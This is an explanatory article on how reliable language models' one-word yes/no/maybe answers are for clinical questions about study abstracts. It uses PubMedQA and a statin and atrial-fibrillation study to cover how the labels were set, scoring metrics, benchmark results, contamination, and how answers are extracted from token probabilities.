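# Yes/No Answers from Language Models to Clinical Questions Based on Trial Abstracts: Reliability and Risks

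## What a yes/no question about a study abstract asks

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People commonly use these programs to read medical research. They give the model an abstract, the short summary at the start of a published study, and ask it a yes/no question.

Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou (2011) ask a yes/no question in the title of their paper, *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* Statins lower cholesterol. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often appears in the days after heart surgery, and coronary artery bypass grafting routes blood around narrowed arteries of the heart. They reviewed the records of 203 patients who had the operation at their hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation developed in 16% of the 77 patients who had been on statins beforehand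 and in 33% of the 126 who had not, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.005). They concluded that statin therapy before the operation "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation after it.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses this study as the worked example for its test set, a collection of research questions that a model must answer yes, no or maybe from an abstract. The reference answer, which evaluators treat as correct, is yes.

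That label is fair, but it leaves out a good deal. It drops the hedge in the surgeons' phrase "seems to reduce". It also doesn't show that all the patients came from one hospital, Sakamoto and colleagues' own Hitachi General Hospital in Japan, or that the study was observational rather than a randomised trial. The surgeons didn't assign patients to take statins or go without them, but grouped them afterwards by what they were taking.

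### The parts of an abstract

Most medical journals ask for abstracts in labelled parts. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, asks for the study's background and purpose, basic procedures, main findings with effect sizes, and principal conclusions. The headings are usually objective, methods, results and conclusion.

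The division matters here because PubMedQA withholds the conclusion. A model taking the test has to work out the answer from the objective, methods and results of the statin study, so it never sees the word "seems". It does see the other two warnings, which are in the methods: the phrase "our hospital" and the statement that the surgeons collected and analysed the data retrospectively, meaning after the events.

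An abstract also omits information from the full paper. ICMJE warns that abstracts often differ from the full text and that many readers read only the abstract. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, notes that some readers do so because they have no access to the full report.

### Randomised trials and observational studies

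In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. The intervention is the treatment being tested, and the comparator is what the other group gets, such as a placebo (dummy pill), usual care or a different drug. NIHR Evidence's *A statin drug during admission for heart surgery* summarises one such trial, STICS, in plain English. The intervention was 20 mg a day of rosuvastatin, a statin, the comparator was a placebo, and 1,922 heart-surgery patients took part. Atrial fibrillation developed in 21.1% of the rosuvastatin group and 20.5% of the placebo group, which is no real difference.

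Random assignment is trusted because it distributes patients' other characteristics, including unmeasured ones, between the groups by chance. In an observational study, researchers only record what happened to patients whose treatment somebody chose for other reasons, and those reasons may also affect the outcome, which is called confounding. In *The Effect of Statins on Bleeding in Isolated Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, a recent retrospective study, for example, 71% of the patients on statins had high blood pressure, compared with 56% of the rest. The study's conclusion still describes statins as "protective" against atrial fibrillation, which implies a causal effect that the comparison cannot establish by itself.

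Researchers try to correct for such differences with statistics, and the correction can change the answer. In *Relationship between preoperative statins use and atrial fibrillation (AF) after cardiac surgery*, an observational analysis of 7,276 patients, 19.8% of those on statins developed atrial fibrillation after surgery, compared with 22.5% of those not on them. After the researchers adjusted for earlier atrial fibrillation, surgical risk and several other factors, the difference almost disappeared. They then compared 1,528 patients on statins with 1,528 similar patients not on them, and found a difference again (20.4% against 24.9%). The same hospital records can therefore lead to a yes or a no, depending on which analysis one reads.

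*Effects of preoperative statin treatment on the incidence of postoperative atrial fibrillation* (Miceli, Fino and colleagues, 2009) reported the opposite. It matched 2,152 bypass patients on statins with a control group in Bristol, and atrial fibrillation was more common with statins, 19.5% against 15.8%. It was also observational, so it doesn't refute the Japanese result, but it was about twenty times as large.

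### What the numbers mean

An outcome is whatever the researchers measure to compare the groups. The primary outcome is the one they name in advance as the main test of the treatment, and secondary outcomes are the others they planned to look at. STICS had two primary outcomes, atrial fibrillation within five days and heart muscle damage, and its secondary outcomes included length of hospital stay. A yes about a secondary outcome usually deserves less trust, because a study that measures many things will show some differences by chance.

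The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. It is not the probability that the treatment has no effect, and it does not account for confounding. For the statin study's main comparison, the p-value was 0.005, or one in 200. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. ICMJE advises against relying on p-values alone, because they do not show how large an effect is or how precisely the study measured it. A large enough trial can produce a tiny p-value for a difference too small for patients to notice.

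The size of an effect can be reported in two ways. In the statin study, the absolute difference is 33% minus 16%, or 17 percentage points, which means 17 fewer cases per 100 patients. The relative difference is given by the risk ratio, which is 16 divided by 33, or 0.48, so the rate was about half as high with the drug. The risk ratio would be the same if the rates had been 0.33% and 0.16%, but the drug would then spare fewer than two patients in a thousand. Hopewell and colleagues therefore recommend that trial reports include both the absolute and the relative difference for any outcome that a patient either has or doesn't have.

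A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and only chance affected the results, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. Sakamoto and colleagues gave one for an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of rates. Their percentages imply that 12 patients in the statin group had atrial fibrillation and 65 did not, compared with 42 and 84 in the other group. The odds are 12/65 and 42/84, and their ratio is 0.37. After adjusting for other factors, the surgeons got an odds ratio of 0.327, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.107 to 0.998.

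An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the interval stops just short of 1. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of nearly 90% in the odds to almost no effect. The p-value for this adjusted result was 0.05, ten times the p-value for the raw comparison, but the reference answer would be yes either way.

### How a model answers in one token

Language models process text as tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. "Yes" is usually a single token, while "fibrillation" may take several. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

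To get a one-word answer, a developer ends the input with an instruction to reply only yes, no or maybe, and stops generation after the first token. In an invented example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80, "no" 0.15 and "maybe" 0.03, and the rest to other tokens. If the software takes the most likely token, the user sees "yes". The user would also see "yes" if the probabilities were 0.50, 0.47 and 0.02.

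These figures are answer probabilities, which measure how likely each word is to come next. A figure of 0.80 does not mean there is an 80% chance that statins prevent atrial fibrillation. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, which can improve the answer, but a yes/no system may still show its user only one word.

### Three questions that one yes can answer

Someone who types the statin question could want to know whether this study found a difference, whether the treatment works, or whether a particular patient should have it.

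An abstract can settle only whether the study found a difference, and this is also what PubMedQA scores. Jin and colleagues concede that, strictly, the answer to most such questions should be "maybe", since it will always change under some conditions. They chose to label a question "yes" if the groups in the study differed significantly on an outcome and "no" if they did not, and they describe the answer as "not universal but context-dependent". Under that rule, the correct answer is "yes" for the Hitachi abstract and would be "no" for the same question about the Bristol abstract. Both answers are supported, meaning that they follow from the text supplied, whether or not they are true in medicine generally.

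Answering whether statins work for this purpose requires considering all the studies together. *Preoperative statin therapy for adults undergoing cardiac surgery* (2024), a Cochrane systematic review, pools eight randomised trials with 5,592 participants. The risk ratio for atrial fibrillation was 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.05, so the results are compatible with either a worthwhile reduction in risk or a slight increase. The reviewers concluded that statins may make little to no difference, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

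There is a reasonable case for the opposite answer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation*, pooled 18 randomised trials with 3,995 participants and found a risk ratio of 0.69, with the benefit confined to bypass patients, the group in the question. But their trials averaged about 220 patients each, compared with about 700 in the Cochrane review. The Cochrane reviewers also excluded any trial without a registered protocol, a public plan that makes it harder to change the outcomes later. *C-reactive protein in cardiovascular disease*, a recent review article, similarly reports that earlier pooled analyses found a benefit, but later ones restricted to trials at low risk of bias did not confirm it.

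A commentator in coverage of *STICS*, the large negative trial, by the cardiology news site TCTMD suggested that the patients may have started the drug too late for it to help. On balance, the better trials support "probably not, or not much", though some doubt remains about bypass patients.

Whether a given patient should take a statin depends partly on harms, alternatives and the patient's other illnesses. In 2021 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommended against starting statins solely to prevent atrial fibrillation after heart or chest surgery. Its committee gave weight to signs of a small extra risk of death around the time of the operation. In STICS, kidney injury was about five percentage points more common with rosuvastatin. Doctors also have other options. Cardiovascular Business' *How to prevent the most common complication after heart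 surgery* lists 15 recommendations on postoperative atrial fibrillation from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' 2026 guideline. The heart-rhythm drug amiodarone is at the top, and statins are not mentioned.

Many patients awaiting a bypass should still be taking a statin, because they have coronary artery disease and the drug lowers their risk of later heart attacks. The NICE committee said explicitly that people already taking statins for other reasons should continue. So the answers for one patient could be yes, the study found a difference; probably not, for preventing atrial fibrillation; and yes, the patient should keep taking the statin. A patient who took a bare "no" as advice and stopped the drug could be harmed.

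Test sets don't always separate these meanings. When Jin and colleagues sorted 200 of their questions by type, 26% asked whether a therapy was good or necessary. One was "Should circumcision be performed in childhood?", which no single study can answer.

### Who asks, and why they want one word

People who test models like yes/no questions because a computer can mark the answers by comparing two labels. Jin and colleagues considered having models write out each study's conclusion instead, but judged that this would be extremely hard because authors' writing styles vary so much. Journals also supply ready-made questions in their article titles. When Jin and colleagues looked, about 760,000 articles in PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical papers, had questions as titles, and roughly half of the titles they checked could be answered yes, no or maybe.

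Yes/no questions appeal to clinicians because their decisions are often binary, such as whether to prescribe a drug. A patient with an operation next week may also want a yes or no answer without having to learn what an odds ratio is.

Literature search tools use short answers because they can also be counted across papers. The tool Consensus has a "Consensus Meter" that sorts the papers it finds into yes, possibly, mixed and no, and shows the share of each. SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, give the example of a search on whether chess training improves children's performance at school. Seven papers counted as yes, two as possibly, four as mixed and four as no. None of the seven yes papers was a randomised trial, a systematic review or a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies), and the papers of those types leaned towards no.

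## Setting the correct answers and scoring against them

To measure how often a model's one-word answers are right, evaluators need a set of questions with agreed answers. Agreement is hard to get because two trained readers often answer the same question about an abstract differently. Evaluators must also choose which labels to allow and how to score the answers. These choices can change a model's score by several points, more than the gap between many current models.

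### How Jin and colleagues built PubMedQA

To build PubMedQA, Jin and colleagues started with about 120,000 articles that had a question mark in the title and an abstract divided into labelled parts. They removed each abstract's conclusion and stored it separately. The rest, about 240 words on average, became the context, the text a model reads along with the question.

They then drew articles at random and discarded those whose titles could not be answered yes, no or maybe. This removed 1,091 of the 2,173 they checked, including one whose title asked whether certain medical placements were "productive or futile".

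Two annotators, both M.D. candidates, labelled the remaining questions. The first read the question, the context and the authors' conclusion. The second read only the question and the context, the same input a model gets. If their labels matched, that label became the reference answer. If not, they discussed the question and dropped it if they still disagreed. This left 1,000 labelled questions, of which 55.2% were yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. Researchers usually report scores on a random half of these, the test set.

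Jin and colleagues took their figures for human performance from the same procedure. On the 500 test questions, the annotator who had seen the conclusions matched the final label 90.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the annotator who had not.

By these percentages, the first annotator's answer differed from the final label on 48 of the 500 questions and the second's on 110. The annotators kept any label they agreed on, so they must have disagreed on at least 110 questions. If they always settled on one of their two original answers, they disagreed on 158, nearly a third, and chose the answer of the annotator who had read the conclusion on 110 of those.

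Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the labels may be wrong. They multiply the two annotators' error rates, 9.6% and 22.0%, and halve the result, because two people who are both wrong won't always choose the same wrong answer. But this assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent, and a confusingly written abstract would tend to mislead both. The error rates also come from comparing each annotator's answers with labels the two had set together, so mistakes they shared weren't counted. The true figure is probably above 1%, though it's hard to say by how much. The first annotator also relied on the researchers' own account of their study, so any spin in the conclusion could carry over into the reference answer.

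PubMedQA has two further parts that nobody labelled by hand. One contains 61,200 questions without answers. The other contains 211,300 artificial questions, which software made from titles phrased as statements. The software moved or added a word such as "is" or "do" to form each question, then set the answer to no if the title contained a negative and yes otherwise. Few of these titles are negative, so the answer is yes for 92.8% of the questions. Jin and colleagues meant this part for early training only. A model trained on it alone could learn to answer yes almost every time.

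### What counts as a yes, a no or a maybe

Jin and colleagues label a question by whether the groups differed significantly, because otherwise nearly every answer would be "maybe" and the test would be trivial. The rule is workable but generous, because the difference can be in "an outcome", not necessarily the primary one. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 5% chance of reaching a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the title question is only whether patients benefit, one such result is enough for an annotator who follows the rule strictly to label the question "yes". A title that names its outcome, like the one about statins and atrial fibrillation, mostly avoids this problem.

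The rule also treats randomised trials and observational studies alike. Jin and colleagues found that subject headings such as "Case-Control Studies" and "Prospective Studies" were more common in PubMedQA than in PubMed generally. Case-control studies are observational, and prospective studies often are too. So a model can score well by correctly reporting what a study found, even if the study could not establish cause and effect.

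"Maybe" has a narrower meaning here than in conversation. The annotators used it when the answer was yes under some conditions described in the paper and no under others, or when the question covered several treatments or diseases and the answer was yes for only some of them. They did not use it for weak evidence. If a trial is too small to show anything, the correct answer under the rule is "no", and a cautious model that replies "maybe" gets no credit.

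Many of the questions need less statistical skill than they seem to. Jin and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that 57.5% required a comparison between groups. But 75.5% of the contexts included a written interpretation of at least some of the numbers. The statin abstract, for example, describes atrial fibrillation as "significantly lower" in one group. A model can often answer such a question by finding the phrase. Only 21% of the contexts gave numbers without any interpretation. Anyone who needs a model to interpret figures should score those questions separately.

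### Two, three or more answers

Other test sets use different answer categories. BioASQ, a competition in searching biomedical literature and answering questions from it, has run every year since 2013, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a survey of medical leaderboards (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025). Its yes/no questions have no third option, and its other questions ask for a fact, a list or a summary. In the full task, systems retrieve relevant documents and then answer from them, so a wrong answer may come from poor searching or poor reading, and a right one may rest on several papers. PubMedQA supplies the abstract, so it tests only the reading.

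Allowing only two labels makes it easier for people to agree on the right one, gives each label plenty of examples, and prevents a model from answering "maybe". This suits questions that have settled answers. But an abstract with mixed results then has no correct label, so the people writing the test have to leave it out or force it into one of the two. If they leave it out, the test doesn't measure how a model handles mixed results, which is where a user most needs a warning.

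Evidence Inference, a test set built from reports of randomised trials, has no "maybe" label. Each question names a treatment, a comparator and an outcome, and the answer is one of three labels: significantly increased, significantly decreased, or no significant difference. Naming the outcome avoids vague questions such as "do patients benefit?", and the labels separate harm from a lack of difference. For example, on whether statins reduce atrial fibrillation after heart surgery, PubMedQA's rule gives "no" for both the STICS trial, where the rates were nearly equal, and the Bristol study, where atrial fibrillation was more common with statins. Labels like those of Evidence Inference would give "no significant difference" for STICS and "increased" for Bristol.

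Even so, "no significant difference" can mean that a trial had too few patients to tell whether a treatment helps, or that it found evidence against a large benefit. In a hypothetical trial, 20 patients get a drug and 20 get a placebo, and a complication develops in 3 of the drug group and 6 of the placebo group. The drug group's rate is half as high, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.14 to 1.7, so the drug might prevent most complications or cause more of them. STICS had 1,922 patients. If its two groups were about equal in size, the interval for atrial fibrillation runs from roughly 0.86 to 1.23, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

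PubMedQA's rule would label both trials "no", but in STICS the drug made little or no difference, while the researchers in the small trial couldn't tell whether there was an effect. Someone who sees only "no" will probably assume there was little or no difference in both. A separate label for uncertain results would help. MedEvidence, a test set based on systematic reviews, has one among its five answers, but *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reports that models rarely choose it and often confuse it with "no difference".

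Extra labels also give annotators more boundaries to disagree about and leave fewer examples for each label. Before labelling starts, a clinician should decide how narrow a confidence interval must be to justify the label "no difference". That threshold depends on how large an effect would matter to patients.

For a new test set, it still seems better to start with more labels than yes, no and maybe. Five would cover most abstracts: the study found the effect asked about, found the opposite, found little or no difference, was inconclusive, or had mixed results. An evaluator can merge these into the three broader labels later, but splitting a plain "no" would mean going back to every abstract.

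### Faulty questions

Some questions have no correct answer because they make no sense. In *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) asked a practising physician to review samples from four question sets, including PubMedQA. The physician judged whether each question was clear and contained enough information, and whether the proposed answers were right.

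Warner and colleagues list four PubMedQA questions with problems. One is "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?", which isn't a question. Another is the bracketed title of a study on tick bites with "Does" added in front. A third, about why dentists at a Mexican university extract certain teeth, is too garbled to understand. The physician objected that the fourth, about walking and cycling near schools in Louisiana, had no clinical relevance.

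One reviewer picked these examples, and Warner and colleagues don't give an error rate. The wording also suggests that the examples come from the artificial part of PubMedQA, because they read as if software had added "do" or "does" to a title that was never a question. The hand-labelled items keep the question that the authors wrote. So the review is a good reason to avoid the artificial questions as a test, but it doesn't show that the 500 test questions are faulty. To find that out, a clinician would have to read a random sample of those 500 and count the bad ones.

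### Accuracy, recall and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. It is easy to understand, but it can hide a complete failure on a rare label. Answering yes to every question in the PubMedQA test set would give an accuracy of 55.2%.

Recall is measured separately for each label. Recall for "maybe" is the number of maybe questions the model got right, divided by the number of questions whose reference answer is maybe. Precision starts from the model's answers instead: of all the times the model answered "maybe", it is the share that were right. The F1 score combines the two:

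F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for yes, no and maybe, so each label counts equally however rare it is. Always answering yes gives a macro-F1 of 23.7%.

Now take an invented model that gets every yes and every no right but also answers yes to every maybe. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the full 1,000 questions, it contains 276 yes, 169 no and 55 maybe questions, and the model's results look like this:

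| Reference answer | Questions | Correct | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 276 | 276 | 100% | 83.4% | 90.9% |
| No | 169 | 169 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maybe | 55 | 0 | 0% | counted as 0% | 0% |

The invented model answers 445 of the 500 questions correctly, an accuracy of 89.0%. Its precision for yes is 276 divided by 331, because it also says yes to the 55 questions whose correct answer is maybe. Its macro-F1 is about 63.6%, the average of its F1 scores for yes (90.9%), no (100%) and maybe (0%). The human annotator who worked without the conclusions had an accuracy of 78.0% and a macro-F1 of 72.2%, so the model scores 11 points higher on accuracy but almost 9 points lower on macro-F1.

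*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests models on patient records instead of abstracts, with the labels yes, no and two kinds of "indeterminate", apparently one for records that lack the necessary information and one for ambiguous records. Every model in the comparison had lower F1 scores on both indeterminate labels than on yes or no. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.81 for yes and 0.77 for no, but 0.63 and 0.60 for the indeterminate labels. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.74 for yes and 0.71 for no, but 0.49 and 0.41 for the indeterminate labels.

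Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because a few questions with a rare answer can strongly affect it. With 55 maybes, each additional one a model gets right raises recall for that label by almost two percentage points. Neither score reflects that some mistakes are worse than others. Answering yes when a drug made no difference could expose patients to a useless treatment, while answering maybe would probably just send someone back to the abstract. A full table of reference answers against model answers is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any score they like from it.

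Few sources publish a confusion matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM PubMedQA* marks each answer from 13 models as correct or incorrect. Together with the reference answers, these marks are enough to calculate recall for each label, but not precision, which requires knowing which incorrect answers the model gave. The results cover 1,000 questions, while most papers use the 500 in the test set, so the overall scores aren't directly comparable.

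### How precise a score on 500 questions is

A different sample of 500 questions would have produced a somewhat different score. For an accuracy of p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.78 and n = 500, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points either way. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on PubMedQA and three other medical question sets. For a model that scored 78.0%, it reports almost the same range, from 74.2% to 81.4%. The margin is much wider for a rare label. A model that gets half of the 55 maybes right has a recall of 50%, plus or minus 13 points.

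When two models answer the same questions, comparing them only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong is more informative than comparing their overall scores. Suppose there are 40 such questions out of 500, and the first model was right on 25 and the second on 15. The first model's overall accuracy is then two percentage points higher. But if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 15% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that the first model is better.

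None of these calculations accounts for wrong labels, odd wording or mistakes in marking the replies, so the real uncertainty is larger than the margin of error.

### What current models score

Recent scores come from tests that Nananukul and Kejriwal ran in September 2026 and from two 2026 papers on medical systems. *Sage-Med*, a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a model of the same name, and *ClinFusion* describes another system. Both papers list general-purpose models for comparison.

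| Who or what answered | Accuracy on PubMedQA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 81.6% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 81.2% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| Sage-Med | 81.0% | *Sage-Med* |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.8% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4% | *ClinFusion* |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 80.0% | *Sage-Med* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.0% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| One human annotator, without conclusions | 78.0% | Jin and colleagues |
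| GPT-5.2 | 77.6% | *ClinFusion* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.2% | *Sage-Med* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.0% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% | *ClinFusion* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.6% | *Sage-Med* |

Nearly all of these scores fall between about 75% and 82%, and the best 2026 score is less than half a point above GPT-4's from 2023. Over the same period, the best score on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, rose from the mid-80s to 94.7%. Size doesn't help much on PubMedQA either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 77.8%, slightly above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 200 times as large and scored 27 points higher on MedQA.

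PubMedQA no longer distinguishes strong models from weak ones, most likely because of its labels. Even the annotator who could read each paper's conclusions disagreed with the final answer about one time in ten. A model that understands an abstract perfectly still has to guess where the annotators drew the line between yes and maybe. Warner and colleagues found that when OpenAI's gpt-oss models reasoned more before answering, they improved on all but two tests in the collection, and PubMedQA was one of the two. We would expect this if the remaining errors were mostly disagreements about labels, but it doesn't prove that they were.

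Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 14 points below Claude Sonnet 4, which is strange because Sonnet 4 is an older model from the same company. Opus 4.6 may have answered "maybe" more often, or the marking software may have misread its replies. Warner and colleagues noticed in early experiments that models sometimes lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format, and that even GPT-5.1 would sometimes write a paragraph when asked for a short answer. A single accuracy figure can't show which explanation is right, but recall for each label would help.

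### Why passing 78% does not mean surpassing experts

Like many papers, Nananukul and Kejriwal list 78.0% as the human expert score. They call the best model's lead over that score marginal because the lower bound of the model's confidence interval is also 78.0%. The comparison also has more basic problems.

The human score comes from one person, an M.D. candidate who answered questions from every field of medicine. A cardiologist reading the statin abstract, or a statistician reading any of them, might do considerably better. Jin and colleagues tested single annotators because their resources were limited, and they describe the results as lower bounds on human performance, since groups of annotators do better than individuals. The human score also has a margin of error of 3.6 points, because this annotator too answered only 500 questions.

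The score also measures agreement with labels that an annotator who had read the conclusions helped to set. Suppose a small study concluded that a treatment worked, and a sceptical reader of the results answered "maybe". The reader would usually be marked wrong, even if the scepticism was justified. A model could outscore that reader by better predicting what papers tend to conclude, which is a different skill from judging evidence. It could also do so by neglecting the questions labelled "maybe", as the invented model did. Most published comparisons give only accuracy, so readers can't check whether this happened.

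A fair comparison between a model and specialists would need several specialists, working under the same conditions as the model, and reference answers set by other people. Until someone makes one, a score of around 80% supports only the claim that a current model agrees with the reference answers on this kind of question about as often as one medically trained reader does.

### Whether models have already read the conclusions

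The conclusions that PubMedQA withholds may still be in a model's training data, because the abstracts are public and developers train models on huge amounts of public text. For instance, a model trained on the full abstract of the statin study, published in 2011, may draw on its conclusion that the drug "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation and answer yes without using the results at all. This is a form of contamination, which Sayed and Schuldt describe as test material getting into the training data by accident.

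Overlap between training data and test material has been a problem since PubMedQA was introduced. BioBERT, which produced the best result in Jin and colleagues' 2019 paper, had already been trained on PubMed abstracts, and it still scored only 68.1%. Today's training sets are far larger. Sage-Med's developers used over 120 million records from biomedical literature, and they name overlap with public tests as a risk. The PubMedQA questions are also public, so a model's training data may include the reference answers themselves.

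It is hard to tell how much this matters. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation by showing models only a question's answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. On the three other medical sets, the best model reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Part of that gap may be because easy questions are also easier to guess from the choices. The method doesn't work for PubMedQA, where the choices are always yes, no and maybe.

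Models seem unlikely to be recalling the conclusions wholesale. The annotator who could read the conclusions scored 90.4%, and models that reliably remembered them would probably come close to that. Instead, models have stayed around 80% for three years while their training data grew. But remembering a few dozen conclusions would be enough to add several points, and the best models are less than four points above the human score.

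Sayed and Schuldt suggest using tests that are private or regularly updated. An updated test of yes/no questions about abstracts is fairly easy to make, because researchers keep publishing papers with questions as titles. An evaluator can collect abstracts that appeared after a model's training data ends, remove the conclusions and have two people label them as Jin and colleagues did. With 300 new questions and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points. A model would have to score about six points lower on the new questions than on the old 500 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The evaluator would still need to check that the new abstracts weren't harder.

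## Asking the model and reading off its answer

Once the reference answers are fixed, an evaluator has to get a yes, no or maybe from the model. The four common ways to do this can produce different answers from the same model and abstract.

The simplest way to get a yes/no answer from a model is to instruct it to reply in one word. A developer can also restrict the output so that the software ignores every token except those on a list, such as yes, no and maybe. A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can compare those of the answer tokens directly, without generating any text. Another option is to let the model reason in writing and then extract a label from the text.

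### From scores to probabilities

A model's token probabilities start out as scores, which can be positive or negative. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. The sum covers all the tokens being compared, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model reads an abstract with mixed results and gives "yes" a score of 2.0, "no" 1.0 and "maybe" 2.2. All other tokens score too low to matter.

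| Answer | Score | exp(score) | Probability with all three allowed | Probability without "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 7.39 | 39% | 73% |
| No | 1.0 | 2.72 | 14% | 27% |
| Maybe | 2.2 | 9.03 | 47% | – |

The model's most likely answer is "maybe", at 47%. If the developer allows only yes and no, the answer becomes "yes" at 73%, even though the abstract and the model's scores haven't changed. Removing "maybe" splits its 47% between yes and no in their existing ratio of about 2.7 to 1. Someone who sees "yes, 73%" can't tell that "maybe" was the most likely answer.

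Software can either take the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, this model would answer "maybe" in 47% of runs and "yes" in 39%. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which makes results easier to reproduce.

### What a forced choice hides

When only "yes" and "no" are permitted, the probability of each depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no" give "yes" a probability of 73%, but so do scores of −20 and −21, even if the model would otherwise have written something else. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) raises the related concern that a model taking a multiple-choice test may choose the least incorrect option instead of a correct one.

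*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading an answer off a model's probabilities can fail badly. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, replying with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one example, a small Qwen3 model gave almost all its probability to "A" because it had started answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together received about five trillionths of the probability, but rescaling their shares to total 100% still produced a forecast. The reader was the same model working from a short note. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether the reader would be right.

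Prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply for it, helped. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the permitted numbers together got more than half the probability on a typical question, for all nine models they checked. The forecasts became better than chance but were still weak.

A system that supplies one abstract and asks one question is probably less prone to this problem, because the prompt contains only one request. But developers often have a second model check the first one's answer, and the second model's prompt usually quotes the original question. In either case, developers can usefully add up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them. If the total is usually below half, they should look at what the model would have written without the restriction.

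The comparison can still be useful when the total is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" when both were tiny, and this still separated correct from incorrect trivia answers fairly well. They also warn that some models split text so that all the permitted answers begin with the same token, such as a space, in which case the first token can't distinguish them. Many commercial services don't return the probabilities needed for these checks.

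### First tokens and written answers

Researchers began comparing token probabilities because early language models were bad at following instructions. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that these models often wrote text that was impossible to interpret as an answer, so ranking the options by probability made sense. Chat models can follow instructions, but they may open with "Sure" or "Based on the abstract", and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word may not match the answer that follows.

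Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often six chat models' first-token probabilities disagreed with their written answers. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer between 9% and 51% of the time. The mismatch rate was highest for Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. On opinion questions, its mismatch rate exceeded 60%, partly because it often refused to answer. These models are now old, and the larger ones had lower mismatch rates, so the rates for current models are probably lower.

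First-token probabilities can also give more accurate answers than the generated text. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, on MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model scored 51.8% when they compared the probabilities of the four option letters and 47.6% when they extracted the answer from its text.

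Prefilling can bring a model's first-token answers closer to its written answers, but how well it works depends on the model. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), the first token after prefilling was a valid option letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions for one model and only 41.2% for another. A developer who plans to use first-token probabilities should therefore compare the first-token answers with the same model's written answers on about a hundred questions and count the disagreements.

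### When one word is not one word

Models also don't always follow instructions to be brief. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, set 29 models maths problems and told them to give only the final answer and never show any working. A third of the replies still ran past 16 tokens. Under a slightly milder instruction, about two-thirds of the long replies contained reasoning steps.

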